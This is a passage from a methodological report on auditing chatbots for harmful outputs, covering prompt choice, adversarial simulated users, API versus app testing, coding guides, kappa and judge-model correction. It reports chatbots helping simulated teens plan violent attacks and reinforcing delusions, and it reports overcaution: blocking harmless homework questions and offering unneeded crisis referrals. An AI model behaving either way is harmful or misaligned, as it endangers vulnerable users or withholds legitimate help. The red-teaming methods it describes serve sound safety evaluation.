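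They tested the result by leaving out each series in turn and then each pair of series, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. This is good evidence that no single source produced the decline. It can't rule out a bias that most of the sources share, and under-reporting is an obvious possibility.

The ratio also depends on what share of harmful outputs people report. If incidence had stayed the same while reporting fell from one event in 1,000 to one in 5,000, the ratio would also have dropped by 80%. The share reported to the AI Incident Database may well have fallen in this way. Its entries roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold, and its few regular contributors could hardly have logged 25 times as many incidents, even if that many had occurred. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the extra reports that publicity brings.

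The other series have different problems. The database of lawsuits includes publishers' copyright claims, which don't multiply when users send more messages. Companies ban more accounts when they spend more on detection, and some bans prevent harm. The team argues that the true decline is therefore steeper than the measured one. That is reasonable for the company series, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the database or the lawsuits.

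One comparison takes both figures from OpenAI. The company's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. The combined ratio fell by more than half each year on average. Better detection may have hidden part of OpenAI's improvement, but the difference between the two declines shows how much the answer depends on which incidents and which usage one compares.

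Deaths per vehicle-mile is a useful measure because authorities in rich countries record nearly every road death, whether or not a newspaper covers it. Chatbot incidents have no such record. The index still supports the claim that usage has grown much faster than recorded incidents, and Trout and colleagues describe their conclusion as directional rather than definitive.

### What outsiders can obtain

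Some researchers get better data through agreements with AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, anonymised information about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. Transluce used it to make the simulated conversations more realistic in an evaluation published in August 2026. But the companies decide which researchers to help and what to reveal, and they may not invite harsh critics.

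The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from the largest online services. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Three months earlier, CCDH had called for large chatbots to be designated (Better Internet for Kids, *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental well-being.

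Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain the DSA's rules on data access. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks in the EU or to judge whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. Article 40(12) also covers unvetted researchers, including those at non-profits, but only for publicly accessible data. That access is useful on X, where posts are public, but offers little on ChatGPT, where almost every conversation is private.

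The Commission has not yet decided how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI declared 159.1 million search users in the EU, which excludes people who only chat without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. This matters for harm research because a user can confide in ChatGPT about suicide or an eating disorder without triggering a search. For the same reason, 159.1 million would be the wrong denominator for harmful outputs in chat.

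Weekly numbers of conversations by topic, age band and model version would give researchers a denominator without their having to read anyone's conversations. OpenAI could withhold the smallest numbers to protect privacy. Article 40(4) seems well suited to such a request, although nobody can test it on ChatGPT until the duties apply.

X's record suggests that a legal duty may not be enough. According to Vergnolle, none of the three annual risk reports the company has published under the Act assessed Grok. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images on the platform. Researchers who collect data without permission also risk being sued. Elon Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, but Conger and colleagues reported in January 2026 that an appeal was pending.

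Researchers would still be unable to measure other kinds of use even if OpenAI cooperated fully. The Act's strictest rules don't apply to chatbots with too few European users, and its research access is meant for risks in the EU, so it may not help someone studying American teenagers. Many businesses build chatbots on OpenAI's models through the API, and OpenAI may not know who their users are or how old they are. People who download a model and run it on their own computers leave no central record of their conversations, so no company could disclose how many there are.

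## Choosing the prompts, accounts and interface to test

In most audits, the auditors send the prompts themselves, so they have to decide what to ask, who to pose as, and whether to use the app or the API. Any of these choices can change the rate of harmful outputs in the test by more than the difference between two products.

### Where the prompts come from

Real conversations are the best source of wording, because users seldom write as a tester would. Prompts drawn from them at random give a low rate of harmful outputs in a test, since most of what people ask is harmless. Random sampling is also an inefficient way to study a rare problem, because a sample of 10,000 WildChat queries would contain only about five on self-harm. Sampling only the conversations about self-harm keeps the users' wording and raises the rate of harmful outputs.

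Surveys show which subjects people bring up and how often, which can help an auditor decide how many prompts to give each subject. They don't show the words people use. In Fake Friend, giving half the prompts instead of a third to eating disorders, the subject with the highest rate of harmful responses, would have raised the overall rate only from 53% to about 56%. The choice of prompts within each subject mattered far more, since 24 of the 60 never drew a harmful response from the API.

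CCDH's researchers drew on earlier studies and known self-harm forums for their prompts about suicide and self-harm, according to the *Fake Friend* report. Forum members probably write more explicitly than a teenager raising the subject for the first time. Explicit requests are likely to raise the rate of harmful outputs for a chatbot that tends to comply, but they can lower it for one whose safeguards respond mainly to obvious danger.

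Many auditors invent their prompts or have a model write them. Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, used prompts that Claude wrote in children's voices. They did not check the wording with child-development specialists or against real children's conversations. They warn that children misspell words, repeat themselves and appeal to emotion in ways that a model may not imitate. It is unclear whether such differences make the measured rate of harmful outputs too high or too low.

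Selecting prompts by their results raises the measured rate of harmful outputs. If an auditor drafts 300 prompts, tries them out and keeps the 60 that drew harmful outputs, the final test will give a very high rate even if the chatbot handled the other 240 well.

### How hard the user pushes

Two prompts on the same subject can differ in how strongly they invite a harmful answer. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, measured this with simulated users. Three psychiatrists developed 30 profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or glorifying an extreme mental state. A language model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from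 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The simulated users were instructed to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. Each conversation ended when the model playing the user judged that it had succeeded, or after ten exchanges. The team calls this method adversarial, and it raises the rate of failures. Scores also varied with the user's aim, and were highest when users glorified their condition, leaned on the chatbot emotionally or wanted help with a risky plan, and lowest when they wanted reassurance. Simulated users in good mental health, with the same six aims, drew significantly less concerning behaviour.

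In a further experiment, the team found the first reply to score 7 or more in a conversation and replaced the user message before it with a calmer one. The chatbot's new reply scored much lower. The team also generated a new reply to the original message for comparison, so random variation between replies can't explain the drop. A single leading message can therefore determine whether a reply counts as harmful.

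Clinicians read 488 of the simulated exchanges and rated 80% of them as broadly plausible or genuine. This suggests the wording is realistic, but it doesn't show how often real patients push a chatbot this persistently.

More explicit danger can raise or lower the rate of harmful outputs, depending on the product. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each in the public interfaces of six products. They simulated six users, with profiles that drew on a Singaporean study of suicides, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. The share of conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour fell from 23% at the thinking stage to 10% at the planning stage for GPT-5.5, but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok 4.3. Testing only the planning stage would therefore show a gap of 90 percentage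 points between the two products, and testing only the thinking stage would show a gap of 42. Liao and colleagues caution that the model labelling the conversations may have been more sensitive to explicit content, which could account for part of the change between stages.

### Single questions and long conversations

A test of single questions is easy to run and repeat, but it misses harm that builds up over a conversation. In the conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated, concerning behaviour increased from one exchange to the next, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. So tests that use longer conversations usually produce higher rates of harmful output.

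Some of the increase comes from counting more replies per conversation. If each reply has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. Liao and colleagues found at least one harmful behaviour in 47% of Claude Sonnet 5's conversations. The average was 1.4 instances per 20 replies, so at most 7% of its replies contained any. Only this per-reply rate is comparable with the result of a single-question test.

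The length of test conversations can also favour one product over another. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 exchanges with GPT-4o and GPT-5 about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience. In the ChatGPT app, the two models suggested outside help about equally often overall. GPT-4o did so most often around the fourth exchange and less and less after that, while GPT-5 rarely did so at first and most often near the end. A test of five exchanges would have made GPT-4o look better. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some people have far more than 20 exchanges with ChatGPT in one sitting.

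Long conversations are also harder to compare, because a simulated user's next message depends on the chatbot's last reply. A chatbot that calms the user down early may get easier messages afterwards, and one that resists an adversarial user may get harder ones. Nepal and colleagues limited this problem in their study of 17 chatbots by having the user repeatedly decline help, whatever the chatbot wrote. A fixed script makes the comparison fairer, but some of its messages will fit the conversation badly.

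### Age and account settings

A persona's age can appear in the account's registration, in the messages or in both, which can affect the protections it gets. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts it knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested it that autumn and published the results in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Testers also used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to find out whether OpenAI's age prediction would move them into the teen version. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about middle school, puberty and other concerns of young teenagers, and sometimes stated that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes mentioned the correct age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

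An auditor who states an age only in the prompt is testing what a child gets from an adult account. This probably raises the rate of harmful outputs, because the teen protections are off. It may still be a realistic test, since children can enter a false birthdate, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many do. An audit about teenagers should test both adult and teen accounts and report the results separately. Separating younger from older teenagers may matter less, as the institute detected no meaningful difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds.

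Default settings are usually the best choice, because they are what a new user gets. CCDH kept them for its Fake Friend accounts, except that it stopped OpenAI from using the conversations for training. Auditors should record the subscription, since companies may give paying users a different model. If an auditor turns on optional protections, the rate of harmful outputs will probably fall, and the result will apply only to families who use them.

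On companion apps, the user also chooses a character. Liao and colleagues tested three on Character.AI, presented as a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. Between 85% and 93% of conversations with each character contained at least five harmful behaviours. That similarity suggests the product itself has a problem, although three characters can't represent the tens of millions that users have created.

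### Country, memory and web search

A rate measured in one country is weak evidence about another. Companies may release features in one country first, and the correct helpline number differs between California and Singapore. Common Sense Media ran all its tests from the San Francisco Bay Area. Liao and colleagues wrote their personas for Singapore, where people may mix English with Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, or use Singlish, the local variety. They note that models trained mainly for American and European users may respond differently to such language. Testing in a less common language or dialect probably raises the rate of harmful outputs, because a safeguard is more likely to miss a sign of distress that was rare in its training.

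Many chatbots can remember earlier conversations, so auditors often switch memory off to keep one test from affecting the next. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats for this reason, but they suspect that memory would worsen the reinforcement of delusions. If so, switching it off lowers the measured rate of harmful outputs. Memory could also lower that rate if a chatbot responds more carefully to someone who has mentioned suicide before. But leaving memory on throughout testing can also be unrealistic, because few real users send hundreds of prompts about crises in a month. It would be more realistic to give each test account some everyday history, such as conversations about homework and hobbies, before the sensitive prompts begin.

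Web search can change answers too. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. They used the API and ChatGPT's website, each with search on and off, and asked every question three times under each of these four conditions, which gave 4,812 responses.

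| Correct answers | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Search lowered accuracy in every comparison. On SafetyBench it also reversed the order, putting the website ahead of the API. These tests score multiple-choice answers rather than harmful outputs, so they can't show whether search raises or lowers the rate of harmful outputs in a test like Fake Friend. Search could supply a dangerous detail that the model lacked, or the number of a local helpline. Auditors should leave search on if ordinary users have it on, and check whether the chatbot searched before each answer.

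### API or consumer interface

The API lets auditors send thousands of prompts in a few hours. But in the app, the company adds hidden instructions, filters and other features to the model. One would expect these additions to make the app safer, and the API therefore to produce a higher rate of harmful outputs in tests. OpenAI objected in October 2025 that tests through the API omit the app's safeguards.

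Fake Friend allows a rough comparison between the API and the app, because CCDH used the same 60 prompts in both. CCDH got at least one harmful response to 36 of the prompts through the API and to 45 in the app. The app's count was higher even though CCDH sent each prompt to the API 20 times. But the testers followed up on refusals only in the app, so the difference could come from the app or from the testers' persistence, and the published figures can't separate the two. If CCDH had also recorded the app's first response to each prompt, readers could have compared the app and the API without the effect of follow-ups.

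Kirgis and colleagues made a fairer comparison in October 2025 by using the same 14 conversation starters for each model in the app and through the API. A model played the user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The team scored each reply for harmful behaviours, such as treating a delusion as true, and for protective ones, such as suggesting help. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was nearly twice as high through the API as in the app, and it suggested help 40 times as often in the app. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and harmful behaviour was higher in the app.

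OpenAI's objection has some support for GPT-4o. Fake Friend also tested that model, so the testers' persistence seems the likelier reason the app did worse there. This inference is tentative because Kirgis and colleagues tested delusions rather than self-harm, eating disorders or drugs, and had just 14 conversations for each combination of model and access route. Their results also show that an API test can distort a comparison between models. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o through both routes, but the improvement was larger through the API than in the app.

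The largest comparison covers more products but fewer harms. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They sent each question to the API and the website within seconds of each other, with memory off, and repeated it five times. Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. All seven systems scored higher there overall, by 1.9 to 4.6 points, though scores on some individual benchmarks were higher through the website.

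Most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so the 3.4 points should not be used to correct a count of harmful outputs. The most relevant benchmark measures sycophancy by describing a personal dispute from each side in turn and checking whether the chatbot sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better on it through the API than on the website, so testing only the API would have made the chatbot look much less sycophantic than the version people use. On the social-bias benchmark, the interface changed the order of two OpenAI models. GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lost to it on the website (90.8% to 93.9%).

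To imitate the app, Wang and colleagues added versions of its hidden instructions that had become public to their API requests. The average gap between app and API results, ignoring its direction, shrank only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the API's randomness settings did not remove the gap either, and changing the amount of reasoning made little difference. The public instructions may have been incomplete or out of date, and companies don't disclose whether the app and the API run exactly the same model. An outsider therefore has no reliable way to convert an API rate into an app rate. API results are still useful for comparing models under fixed conditions and for businesses that build on the API, but claims about what teenagers see in the app need to be tested in the app.

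### Testing the product as sold

Parents choosing a chatbot for a child also rely on alerts, time limits and other features outside the model. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that OpenAI's announcements would lead parents to expect ChatGPT to tell them if their child was in trouble, not to act like the child's friend, and to help with learning instead of just doing the homework. An auditor can check each of these. Before testing the product, Common Sense Media had published questions about it in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Publishing them first made it harder to choose questions afterwards to suit the results.

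The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. It sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. The accounts had default settings, and some were linked to a parent's account.

To check the parental alerts, testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. The institute's wider tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

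OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It had told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. The institute then found that it had tested some accounts less than three hours after linking them and others later, but it did not publish the number of each. OpenAI's objection therefore weakens the claim about account history, but the test is still relevant to parents. OpenAI added the three-hour delay to its help page only after the institute's review, so parents who linked accounts during a crisis before then would not have known that they had to wait.

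The objection applies less to the results on ChatGPT's own replies, which don't depend on an alert reaching a parent. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. On accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT named a crisis hotline in response to 33% of these prompts before the launch and 23% after it. It encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult in response to 87% before the launch and 94% after it. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen settings may not have caused either change.

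Testing in the app also revealed problems that API tests could not have found. During an escalating conversation about symptoms of psychosis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the tester preferred. Reminders to take a break appeared only twice in nearly 2,000 prompts, each time in a single chat of more than 150 messages. None appeared during three-hour sessions that testers had split across several chats.

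The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, which is a judgement about several features and how serious their failures would be, not the share of tests that failed. The tests left out voice conversations and image generation, which teenagers may use. ABC News notes that Common Sense Media is partly funded by OpenAI and other technology companies, including companies whose products it evaluates.

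### Ordinary, sensitive and adversarial prompts

An auditor can make a result much easier to interpret by dividing the prompts into three groups. Ordinary prompts are everyday requests with no sign of risk. In sensitive prompts, the user reveals distress or raises a dangerous subject but does not press for harmful content. Adversarial prompts try to obtain a harmful output or get round a refusal. The auditor should assign each prompt to a group before the test, based only on its wording. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to call a prompt adversarial because it produced a harmful output.

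Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts of each kind to two invented chatbots.

| Prompts | Sent to each | Harmful, Chatbot A | Harmful, Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 2 (1%) | 8 (4%) |
| Sensitive | 200 | 20 (10%) | 30 (15%) |
| Adversarial | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| All | 600 | 142 (24%) | 118 (20%) |

Chatbot B has the lower overall rate but higher rates on ordinary and sensitive prompts. If the auditor had sent 300 ordinary, 240 sensitive and 60 adversarial prompts, the overall rates would have been 10.5% for A and 12% for B, and A would have looked safer. With separate rates, a parent worried about a child who mentions feeling low can check the rate for sensitive prompts, and someone studying deliberate misuse can check the rate for adversarial ones. CCDH similarly reported separate figures of 41% and 82% for ChatGPT.

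The ordinary group should include harmless questions close to a dangerous subject, such as homework about anatomy. A company can lower the test rate by making its chatbot refuse more requests, but a chatbot that refused all of them would have a rate of zero and be useless. Ersoz and colleagues found that ChatGPT often blocked harmless educational questions of this kind on a child's account. The Youth AI Safety Institute found a milder problem: ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, although the psychiatrists thought none of them needed one. The auditor should therefore report unnecessary refusals and referrals alongside the test rate.

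### Limits on automated testing

Testing through the app is slow, and companies' terms of service may forbid automating it. Wang and colleagues warn that such terms can apply even to research, and that anyone repeating their work may face legal or practical obstacles. They limited their software to 150 questions every three hours and paused it for two hours whenever they reached a site's own limit. At that pace, the 1,200 responses in Fake Friend's API test would take about a day.

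Testing the app by hand avoids automation but takes a lot of work. Kirgis and colleagues needed 560 manual exchanges for the app half of their study. It takes less work to run the full list through the API and a random selection of the same prompts by hand in the app, without follow-ups. The auditor can then publish both rates for the selected prompts to show how far the API result differs from what users get. An auditor who does automate the app should first read the company's current terms, keep the volume low and consider asking for permission. But a company that knows about a test in advance could treat the test accounts differently, so the auditor should disclose any such agreement when publishing the results.

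## Defining and labelling a harmful output

Two careful teams could label the same chatbot transcripts and publish very different rates of harmful responses because they defined "harmful" differently. A test by CCDH and CNN led to a dispute with OpenAI over which responses should count as harmful.

### The Killer Apps test

*Killer Apps*, which CCDH and CNN published in March 2026, tested whether ten popular chatbots would help someone plan a violent attack. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They used 18 scenarios about school attacks, assassinations and bombings, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, as Hart reports in *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study*. In each scenario, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two more asked for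 practical help. The researchers ran every combination twice and collected 720 responses, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. That is 72 for each chatbot.

The researchers recorded whether each response assisted the user, refused, discouraged violence or encouraged it. A response counted as assistance only if it was "actionable". Kaun (2026), in slides presented for CCDH, gives the examples of where to buy weapons near a particular place, which weapons do the most harm, and maps of schools and political offices.

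On average, the chatbots assisted in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. ChatGPT assisted in 61%. Claude refused in 68% and Snapchat's My AI in 54%.

CCDH's headline finding that eight in ten chatbots assist would-be attackers means that eight of the ten chatbots tested assisted in more than half of their responses. Snapchat's My AI fell just short of that threshold. If the researchers had labelled as few as four of its 72 responses differently, the headline could have been nine in ten. The margin of error adds further uncertainty.

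The categories overlap, so their percentages don't add up to 100. Claude discouraged violence in 76% of its responses but refused in only 68%, so at least six responses discouraged the user without refusing. Character.AI encouraged violence seven times, and in six of those cases it also gave practical help. The 12% average for discouragement is misleading because Claude supplied nearly two thirds of the discouraging responses. The other nine chatbots averaged about 5%.

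### Judging the words or the user's intent

OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", according to Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. It objected that the test had merged public information, such as maps, with advice on weapons, which it said ChatGPT had refused to give. (OpenAI and Google also replied that newer models had replaced the ones tested.)

The 61% figure can't show how much of OpenAI's objection is right, but separate rates for requests about places and weapons would. In the example that Gizmodo prints, one request for help concerns a place and the other a weapon. If every conversation followed that pattern, ChatGPT received 36 requests of each kind and assisted with 44 of the 72. It may have assisted with all 36 requests about places and only eight about weapons (22%), or with all 36 about weapons and only eight about places. Either way, it would have given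 some advice on weapons, and the Irish Examiner describes one such answer, to a user asking about attacks on synagogues.

CCDH argues that a response should be judged by the intent the user has already shown, so a school map that is harmless to give a new parent is not harmless to give a user who has just been talking about school shooters. The researchers deliberately put signs of intent in the prompts, and Ahmed wrote that the requests "should have prompted an immediate and total refusal", according to Security Management. The companies accept much of this principle. OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse to facilitate illicit behaviour, and Meta told reporters that it was working on recognising intent "even when the prompts themselves appear benign". One of Claude's refusals listed the worrying pattern across the user's earlier messages, which shows that a chatbot can recognise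 intent in this way.

CCDH's standard is right for the claim that chatbots overlook signs of a dangerous user, but less suitable for the claim that they give attackers knowledge they would otherwise lack. An auditor could test the first claim more directly by also sending the practical requests without the messages that reveal intent. If a chatbot supplied a map 95% of the time to a user who had shown no warning signs and 90% of the time to one who had just talked about school shooters, the warning signs would have had almost no effect.

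Other groups test for harm that neither standard covers. ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), from a research group that studies extremism, examines antisemitism, misogyny and anti-migrant hate in three phases: priming a user for extremist ideas, reinforcing them, and escalating towards action. A chatbot that spent an hour agreeing with a misogynist would fail in the second phase without having given any "actionable" assistance. According to Jankowicz's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (2026), the Christchurch Call Foundation has tested 11 chatbots for a similar risk. A chatbot could therefore rank well in *Killer Apps* and badly in these tests without any team having made a mistake.

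### Writing a coding guide

A coding guide contains written instructions and examples for labellers to follow when classifying responses. It works best with several grades of severity, because a harmful-or-not label doesn't record how bad the harmful responses were. The table shows one possible scale and an invented result for 200 responses.

| Grade | What the response does | Responses | Test rate if harm starts at this grade |
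|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuses a dangerous request, or helps safely | 90 | |
| 1 | Contains nothing dangerous but ignores a clear warning sign | 40 | 55% |
| 2 | Gives general information that helps only slightly | 36 | 35% |
| 3 | Gives specific help that makes the harm easier | 24 | 17% |
| 4 | Urges the user on, or supplies a plan that fits their situation | 10 | 5% |

A campaign group and the chatbot's maker could use the same labels but different thresholds, and report that 55% and 5% of responses were harmful. An auditor should therefore choose the main threshold before testing and publish the number of responses at every grade. Averaging the grades is unwise because it treats four responses that each ignore a warning sign as equal to one that gives a detailed plan.

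The guide also needs a rule about information that anyone can find. Labellers could spend five minutes with a search engine and record whether they found the same information in the same detail. A street map adds almost nothing to what a search gives. A reply that selects a weapon for a stated purpose may add something even if every fact in it is public, because the chatbot made the selection. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says in Education Week (2025) that a chatbot can deliver the same information in an encouraging tone. Tone should therefore have its own label. Ahmed's claim that a chatbot can quickly help someone turn "a vague impulse" into a workable plan is also partly about added risk, but *Killer Apps* had no comparison with a search engine, so it can't show how much a chatbot speeds up the planning.

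Many responses fall between refusal and plain assistance. Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles. The grade should depend on what the user received, so this response would get the same grade as one without the warning, and the labeller would note the warning separately. Similarly, Character.AI encouraged violence in one reply and only afterwards announced that a filter had been triggered. That reply should count as harmful if the user could read it before the announcement.

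Labellers will still come across cases that the guide doesn't settle, so they need a default rule. Pew Research Center (2020) told coders of survey answers to give respondents the benefit of the doubt. The *ARDC Coding Guide*, written for classifying the impacts described in case studies, instead tells uncertain coders to include a category. Either rule can be reasonable, but an audit that labels doubtful outputs harmful will report a higher rate than one that doesn't, so readers need to know which rule it used.

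Unnecessary refusals should be counted separately from harmful outputs. If an auditor combined the two in one failure rate, a chatbot that refused homework questions could get the same score as one that gave out suicide methods. In one refusal in *Killer Apps*, My AI said only that it could not provide information about buying guns, which suggests that it may have reacted to the topic and not to the user's intent. It might have given a hunter the same answer. A test in which all the users are would-be attackers can't show whether a chatbot recognises danger or just avoids the subject.

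### Grading the questions before the answers

A study from RAND, an American research organisation, shows how to measure both kinds of failure with one set of questions. Ryan McBain and colleagues published it in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025. They asked 13 clinicians to sort 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. They then sent each question 100 times to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and labelled the 9,000 responses as direct or indirect. Indirect responses included refusals to answer and referrals to a hotline.

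None of the three chatbots answered a very-high-risk question directly, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones directly. Between those extremes, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish one level of risk from another. Gemini's odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's. An audit that counted only direct answers to dangerous questions would have made Gemini look best, without showing that it often declined even questions about basic statistics.

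The clinicians rated the questions in advance, so a chatbot's wording could not influence the standard, and the same standard applied to all three products. Psychiatrists likewise decided in advance which of the Youth AI Safety Institute's prompts called for a crisis resource. The weakness of this approach in the RAND study is that the labels "direct" and "indirect" are crude. A direct answer to a medium-risk question may be careful and include a helpline, while an indirect one may be a cold refusal to someone in distress. Grading the responses for severity as well would separate these cases.

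### Having two people label each response

Even with a good guide, labellers make mistakes and interpret rules differently. Two people should therefore label each response, or at least a random sample of responses, without seeing each other's labels. In Fake Friend, a second researcher checked the first one's labels. This catches mistakes, but a checker who sees the first label is less likely to reach a different view. Removing product names from the transcripts also helps, because a labeller may expect one company's chatbot to do badly. Stock phrases can still reveal which chatbot wrote a response.

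The labellers can practise on responses that won't be in the final results, discuss their disagreements and improve the labelling guide. *Please explain your response*, a guide to analysing free-text answers, has practice materials and advice on working with a second coder. During the audit, the labellers should record their own decisions before any discussion. A third person can then settle the disagreements, and the auditor should publish how often the labellers disagreed.

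The percentage of responses on which two labellers agree can be misleading when harm is rare. Here is an invented result for 1,000 responses.

| | Second labeller: harmful | Second labeller: not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: harmful | 20 | 20 |
| First labeller: not harmful | 20 | 940 |

The labellers agree on 96% of responses, which sounds excellent. But at least one of them labelled 60 responses harmful, and they agree on only 20 of those. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

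kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each labeller calls 4% of responses harmful, so if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.04² + 0.96², or 92.3%, of responses. Kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If each labeller had called half the responses harmful, 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92. Because kappa depends so much on how common harm is, the auditor should also publish the four numbers in the table. For severity grades, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between grades 3 and 4 as less serious than one between 0 and 4.

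High agreement between labellers doesn't prove that their labels are right. Two campaigners who share a strict view of harm may agree on nearly everything, as may two employees of the chatbot company who share a lenient view. An auditor can guard against this by asking an outside clinician, or someone who doubts the audit's premise, to label a sample using the same guide.

### Using a model as the judge

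People need weeks to read thousands of responses, so many auditors use a judge model, an AI model that labels them. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. "Harmful" here means harmful according to trained people who apply the coding guide. An auditor who knows both figures can correct the judge's result:

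true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed rate of 5% gives a corrected rate of 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. An observed rate of 53% gives 0.50 / 0.87, or about 57%.

The correction lowers one rate and raises the other because the balance between false alarms and misses depends on how many responses are harmful. If 23 of 1,000 responses are harmful, the judge correctly flags about 21 of them but also wrongly flags about 29 of the 977 harmless ones (3%), so most of the 50 flagged responses are harmless. If about 575 are harmful, it misses 57 and wrongly flags only 13. If the observed rate were below 3%, the corrected rate would be negative, which means that false alarms alone could account for every flagged response. This judge is therefore not useful for measuring a harm that occurs once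 in 1,000 responses.

A judge may also make more mistakes on one product than on another. If two chatbots both give harmful responses 5% of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.97 for the first chatbot's short replies and 0.93 for the second's long ones, it will flag about 7% of the first chatbot's replies and 11% of the second's. Applying the same correction to both would leave a false gap between them, so the auditor has to check the judge separately for each product. The auditor also has to check it separately for different kinds of prompts, since Liao and colleagues suspected that their judge was more sensitive to explicit content.

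To check a judge, people need to read some of the responses it passed as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses. Labellers read all 100 and find that 70 are harmful. They also read a random 300 of the other 900 and find six harmful ones, or 2%, which suggests 18 among the 900. The estimated total is 88 harmful responses, or 8.8%, compared with the 10% that the judge flagged. The judge's estimated sensitivity is 70/88, or about 80%, and its specificity is about 97%. If the labellers had read only the flagged responses, they would have reported 7% and could not have estimated how many harmful responses the judge missed.

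The same check works on human labellers. For a study described in Pew Research Center's *Appendix C* (2020), one senior researcher coded more than 360,000 survey answers. Five colleagues then independently recoded answers from all 6,940 respondents who had given at least one suspect answer, and from 3,000 randomly chosen respondents who had given none.

### What a judge missed in real conversations

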